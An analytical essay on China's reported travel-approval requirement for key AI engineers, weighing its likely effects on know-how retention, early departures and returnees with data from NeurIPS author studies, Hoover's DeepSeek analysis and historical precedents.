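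In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, says that when visa rules, export controls and travel scrutiny make people less mobile, "what stops moving is the tacit layer." Li expected elite researchers and founders to still be able to cross borders, but students and mid-career engineers to find it harder. China's approval requirement, however, targets the elite, whom Li thought least likely to be held back.

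A small number of people may hold much of this knowledge. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published a study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of DeepSeek's seven foundational papers. The papers have 356 authors, but only 31 appear on all seven. Authorship is a rough measure of knowledge, since someone listed on every paper may have only maintained the servers. Still, officials could cover much of DeepSeek's experience with a fairly short list of people. Chinese regulators also seem to consider small groups important. According to The Business Times, they objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and related data out of the country.

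Prior approval makes each step of a move abroad more difficult. An engineer considering a job in Singapore might normally fly there for an interview, return to meet the team and go a third time to look at schools. If she is on the approval list, she has to ask officials before every trip and either explain why she is going or lie about it. Someone only mildly interested in the job may never go to the first interview, though a determined person may still find a way to leave.

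The limits can also protect know-how without keeping engineers in China forever. Suppose an engineer develops a training method that gives her Chinese company an eight-month lead over its rivals. If officials delay her departure by a year, they protect that lead even though she eventually leaves. Her new employer will still benefit from her general skill, but the secrets she knows about the method will be out of date.

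Official pressure can also change what companies do. MiroMind, an AI company backed by the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, had arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where it could get computing power. The Business Times writes that regulators warned the company in March 2026 about moving technical staff abroad. Chen then set up a "firewall" between its Chinese and global operations, which barred sharing code across the border and reduced the movement of staff and data. As a result, MiroMind could no longer combine its Chinese and foreign teams. This happened before Bloomberg reported the approval list, so it can't be attributed to the list. But it shows that Beijing can reduce the flow of know-how through a private AI company without stopping individual employees at the border.

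### Papers, model weights and calls

Foreign engineers already learn a great deal from DeepSeek's papers and downloadable models, and limiting travel by DeepSeek's staff does not protect that knowledge. The exemptions in the draft export catalogue would leave most of this material open.

But companies can choose to publish less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. If Chinese companies become as secretive, more of their know-how will exist only in private files and in engineers' heads, and travel limits will matter more.

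Remote contact is a harder problem for Beijing. An engineer who may not fly to San Francisco can still tell someone there, "We spent three months on that idea and it doesn't work at scale," which could save a rival a lot of money. The travel limits better protect skills that are hard to teach over a video call, such as noticing early that a training run is failing. A colleague might pick up that skill by working next to her for a year.

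Beijing has to rely on export rules, monitoring and an engineer's loyalty or fear to keep her from passing facts abroad. A call can leave a record, which makes it risky for someone officials already consider important. But foreign researchers can still visit her in Hangzhou, and hackers can steal information from the company's network without an engineer's help.

### Leaving before being listed

The approval list may encourage some people to leave early. Bloomberg's May story in The Straits Times warned that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Tom's Hardware added that they could leave before they are on the list and develop their skills abroad.

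A hypothetical example shows when this would make sense. A 25-year-old engineer in Hangzhou wants to work in China for five years and then move to a foreign lab. By then she will be leading training runs, and she expects that officials may list her. The table uses invented numbers for the value of each path to her, in millions of yuan, counting both pay and personal preferences such as living near her parents.

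| Path | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | Abroad, 1.5 a year | Abroad, 4 a year | 27.5 |
| Stay, then move abroad | China, 2 a year | Abroad, 4 a year | 30 |
| Stay, but officials block the move | China, 2 a year | China, 3 a year | 25 |

Without an approval list, she would stay for five years and then go, because 30 is more than 27.5. If officials block her move, she ends up with 25, so being blocked costs her 5 million yuan. Suppose she thinks officials refuse 80% of listed people who want to take a job abroad. The expected value of staying is then:

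30 − 5 × (chance of being listed) × 0.8

If she puts her chance of being listed at 20%, staying is worth 29.2 million and she stays. At 50% it is worth 28 million, which is still better than leaving. The two choices are worth the same at 62.5%. At 90%, staying is worth only 26.4 million, so she should leave now.

Her belief about how often officials refuse matters just as much. If she were certain to be listed but thought that officials refused only 40% of such moves, staying would be worth 28 million and she would stay. Real engineers don't know their chances of being listed or refused, because both the list and the decisions are secret. A few rumours of refused trips could therefore persuade engineers to leave even if officials would never have listed them.

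Higher pay at home would solve the problem more simply. If her company made years 6–10 in China worth 4 million a year, she would lose nothing if a move were blocked, and she would stay no matter how likely she was to be listed. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, made a similar argument in a Lianhe Zaobao interview that The Business Times carried. He said rewards work far better than penalties for keeping talent and encouraging innovation, and warned that trying to control people's movement has risks.

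The example leaves out some things that would push her towards leaving. The 5 million yuan may understate how much she hates the thought of being trapped. If officials extend the requirement to her husband and children, being listed would be a burden to her even if they approved every trip. But she may not be able to leave, since she needs a foreign employer and a visa.

An engineer who leaves China at 25 also takes less know-how with her than one who leaves later. She has her education and perhaps a year or two of experience, but she hasn't yet led the training runs that would make her worth listing. Beijing would protect its current secrets but lose someone who might have produced new ones. Whether China benefits overall depends on how many people like her leave, which nobody has counted.

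### Will Chinese researchers abroad still return?

The limits could also deprive China of knowledge from abroad. Tom's Hardware warned that they might discourage Chinese engineers in other countries from going home. For example, a Google DeepMind researcher who joined ByteDance would bring experience of how a leading foreign lab works, but officials might put her on the approval list because of that experience. She might then be unable to leave China if she changed her mind about the job.

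The most often cited data on such people cover those who had already left China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at a US institution. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

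The study covers only 100 people, so chance alone could put the share who stay anywhere from about 79% to 92%. It also classifies institutions by headquarters location, so someone who had moved to a US company's laboratory in Beijing would presumably still count among the 87.

All 100 people in the study had left China by 2019, and many had built careers or families in the United States. Engineers who have worked only in China may be much less likely to want to leave, and the study did not include them. So one can't conclude from the 87 who stayed abroad that Chinese AI engineers who leave nearly always stay away, or that Beijing must therefore keep them in. Judging the approval requirement would take a sample of engineers working in China and a count of how many leave each year.

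The study is more informative about returns. Only ten people went back in six years, but they include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Another also founded a startup, two took leading roles at technology companies and five became professors at top universities. If the limits had deterred only Yang from returning, China would have lost a great deal.

More people seem to have returned to China in the years just before the limits. In March 2026, The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2025, compared with 12% in 2019. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings because The Economist took a new sample of authors in 2025 and included people who had studied in any foreign country, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed one group that was at US institutions from the start.

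Recruiters quoted by the Greek technology site InfoCom in April 2026 said that more than 30 senior researchers based in the United States had moved to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before. Recruiters have an interest in describing a lively market, but some of the moves are public:

- Wu Yonghui went from Google DeepMind to ByteDance.
- Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist.
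- Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs was therefore mistaken when it wrote that no high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies had been publicly reported. Its broader argument is better, that countries such as the United States and Britain became scientific centres because talented people could come, work and leave again. A country that may not let them leave is less attractive to them.

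The counterargument is that most of the reasons to return to China have not changed. The Economist's interviewees mentioned a strong job market, interesting work and being close to family, and US visa rules and suspicion of Chinese researchers also push people to leave. Someone who plans to spend the rest of her life in Beijing loses little if she needs permission for a holiday. The limits should matter most to people who want to move back and forth, who may also bring the most foreign know-how. All the figures on returns predate Bloomberg's report, so they cannot show whether anyone has changed plans because of it.

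Returning researchers have mattered to Chinese science more widely. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* drew on more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022, mostly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so the result may not carry over to AI companies. Dai Mingjie of the South China University of Technology told Lianhe Zaobao that China's controls were "defensive and limited". He also said that the movement of people across borders had helped China's technology industry learn faster. If so, Beijing has more to lose when fewer researchers return than a government whose experts all trained at home.

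### Hiring at home

Bloomberg's warning that the limits could hurt hiring applies less to competition between Chinese companies, because an engineer who leaves Alibaba for ByteDance may be just as likely to need approval for foreign travel. Both companies would instead lose candidates to foreign employers, and perhaps to lower-profile jobs in China.

Listing engineers by importance may also make them reluctant to look important. An engineer might turn down the post of training lead, or ask her company to leave her name off a paper. A company might shorten its author lists to make its staff less visible. Nobody has reported this happening, but it would harm the company even if no one left the country.

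Recruiting abroad is a more practical difficulty. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes a University of Toronto graduate student working on AI in biology who visited ByteDance's stand at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025. Such a student will probably want to talk to the people who do the research. If those researchers need permission to fly and officials refuse or answer too late, the company has to send someone else. Higher pay can make up for some of this. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that leading Chinese technology companies were already offering 2 to 3 million yuan a year for technical management posts.

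The companies' problem would be finding the next ten people who can run a very large training job. China's general shortage of AI staff is little help in judging the limits, because the labour ministry has estimated it at more than five million people, and an approval list of a few hundred or even a few thousand engineers would hardly change that figure.

### More researchers were already staying

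The newest large count of where AI researchers work is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The Economist's smaller study covered almost 4,000 authors on 600 randomly chosen papers from the same conference. The table combines both studies with Sheehan and Zhuang's earlier figures. A range means the sources differ.

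| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese first degree, who work in China | About 37% | 57–58% | 68–69% |
| All authors, working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 37–41% |
| All authors, working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 32–34% |

The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China (first row) rose by more than 30 percentage points in six years, before anyone reported that engineers at private companies needed approval to travel. Ma and Yang attribute the latest part of the rise to plentiful jobs in China's AI industry and tighter US visa rules. China was already keeping more of its researchers without the approval list, so officials will not be able to credit the list with the increase if the share reaches 72% in 2027.

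InfoCom reports a similar trend among students. The share of Tsinghua University engineers applying to US institutions fell from 50% before 2020 to 20% in 2026. On these figures, far fewer people were leaving than a few years earlier, which makes a wave of early departures less likely but also leaves fewer departures for the limits to prevent.

The Carnegie count gives China a "net loss" of 1,729 researchers in 2025. This figure appears to compare where people studied with where they work now, rather than count departures that year, so some of these people will have left decades ago. In the sample of somewhat over 10,000 authors, 57% had a Chinese first degree and 41% worked in China, and that difference of 16 percentage points comes to roughly 1,700 people.

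NeurIPS authors are also an imperfect stand-in for the engineers on the approval list. The Economist notes that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many leading American researchers work in labs that publish little. An engineer who runs DeepSeek's training cluster may never submit a paper to NeurIPS. The counts probably overstate China's share of the world's best AI talent, but the trend in how many Chinese researchers stay home is too large for this problem to explain.

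In the Hoover study, 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. That is 53.5%, slightly less than the 55.2% in their first study a year earlier. Ten of the 31 people who appear on every paper are in this group. The Economist wrote that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. This and the Hoover figures can both be true, since a researcher can spend a year at a foreign university without taking a degree there.

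*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, found that 24% of DeepSeek contributors had US ties and that 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States. DeepSeek's success therefore owes much to people who trained in China. Such engineers may have fewer contacts abroad and less wish to leave, so the limits might do the company little harm but also prevent very few departures.

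DeepSeek's contributors have moved both into and out of China. In the 2026 study, 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China, and almost 30% ended up elsewhere. Some people who worked on DeepSeek's papers are apparently outside the country already, and the new approval requirement cannot keep their know-how in China. DeepSeek has also gained from the kind of movement that Beijing now wants to control. The 80 authors with a US affiliation had the highest citation counts, and most of them now work in China.

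The group of 31 was the same size in the first study, which covered five papers, as in the second, which covered seven. If both studies required a person to appear on every paper, these must be the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. None of them would then have dropped out by the V4 paper in April 2026. For about a year of that time, DeepSeek had reportedly restricted some engineers' travel. The restrictions may have helped to keep the group together, but good colleagues and a famous employer could have done the same. A listed author could also have resigned shortly before the V4 paper came out.

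### Older limits on skilled workers

Governments have tried to keep skilled workers at home before. In the 18th century, Britain banned artisans from leaving to work abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York anyway in 1789. He had memorized the design of the machines, and he built the first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill in the United States. Parliament repealed the ban on artisans in 1824.

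Slater's case shows that a travel limit may achieve little if even one person evades it. China can enforce its rules far better than Britain could, because its border officers can check passports against databases. Slater's knowledge also stayed useful for many years, while an AI engineer's secrets may be out of date within one or two. Nor does a single case show how many artisans stayed in Britain because of the ban.

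The Soviet Union offers better evidence. It let few of its scientists emigrate until shortly before its collapse, and many then moved to the United States. In *Immigration and Ideas* (2015), the economist Ina Ganguli found that Americans cited these scientists' Soviet-era papers more after the scientists arrived. Even published knowledge had spread less while its authors were stuck at home, which supports the idea that travel limits can limit the spread of knowledge.

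The effect is probably weaker for Chinese AI. Much Soviet research appeared in Russian, and contact with foreigners was difficult. Chinese AI researchers publish in English, and a foreign lab can run their newest open model the day it comes out. The author's presence therefore matters less for published work than it did in 1990, though the Soviet comparison is closer for unpublished methods. The Soviet border was also almost closed, whereas an engineer on China's approval list may get permission for many of her trips.

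Research on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for a time, is more relevant to the early-departure problem. Michigan began to enforce these agreements in 1985 after a legal change that seems to have been accidental, which let researchers compare the state with others. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors in Michigan then changed jobs less often. In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that enforcement also drove inventors to states where such agreements did not bind them.

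Both results could apply in China. The limits may keep most engineers in place while pushing out some of those with the best alternatives. But moving from Hangzhou to California requires a visa, a new language at work and, for people on the list, official permission, none of which is needed to move from Detroit to California. The push to leave should therefore be weaker in China, at least for engineers who have no contacts abroad.

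### What would show success or failure?

Beijing presumably cares most about keeping know-how in China, but that effect is the hardest to observe. A foreign lab that starts using an unpublished method from Hangzhou will not announce where it got the idea, and its engineers may have found the method independently. If no such case comes to light, the limits could be working or a leak could have gone unnoticed. Movements of people are easier to count, and several of the figures above offer a starting point.

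| Measure | Level before the limits became known | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek authors on every foundational paper | 31 in April 2026 | Few leave for foreign labs | Several appear at foreign labs |
| Senior US-based researchers moving to China | More than 30 in the year to April 2026 | About as many or more | A return to single digits |
| Tsinghua engineers applying to US institutions | 20% in 2026 | No increase | A clear increase |

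None of these would be proof. DeepSeek's core group was apparently stable before Bloomberg reported the list, so another stable year would be weak evidence that the limits work. If five members left for foreign labs, that would be much stronger evidence of failure. A rise in applications from Tsinghua could mean that students want to leave before officials notice them, or that the United States has made visas easier to get. Checking whether applications to Canada and Singapore also rose would help distinguish between these explanations.

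The next NeurIPS count will come too early to be much use. Authors usually submit their papers in May, so most of those at the December 2026 conference chose their jobs before Bloomberg's first story. The 2027 conference could provide the first useful data, but researchers would still need to separate people likely to be on the list from others, for example by comparing senior staff at leading AI companies with university researchers in the same field. If the company staff left less often than before and the academics did not, the limits would be a plausible reason. If young company engineers also began to leave more often, Beijing would be losing some future experts in order to keep its current ones.
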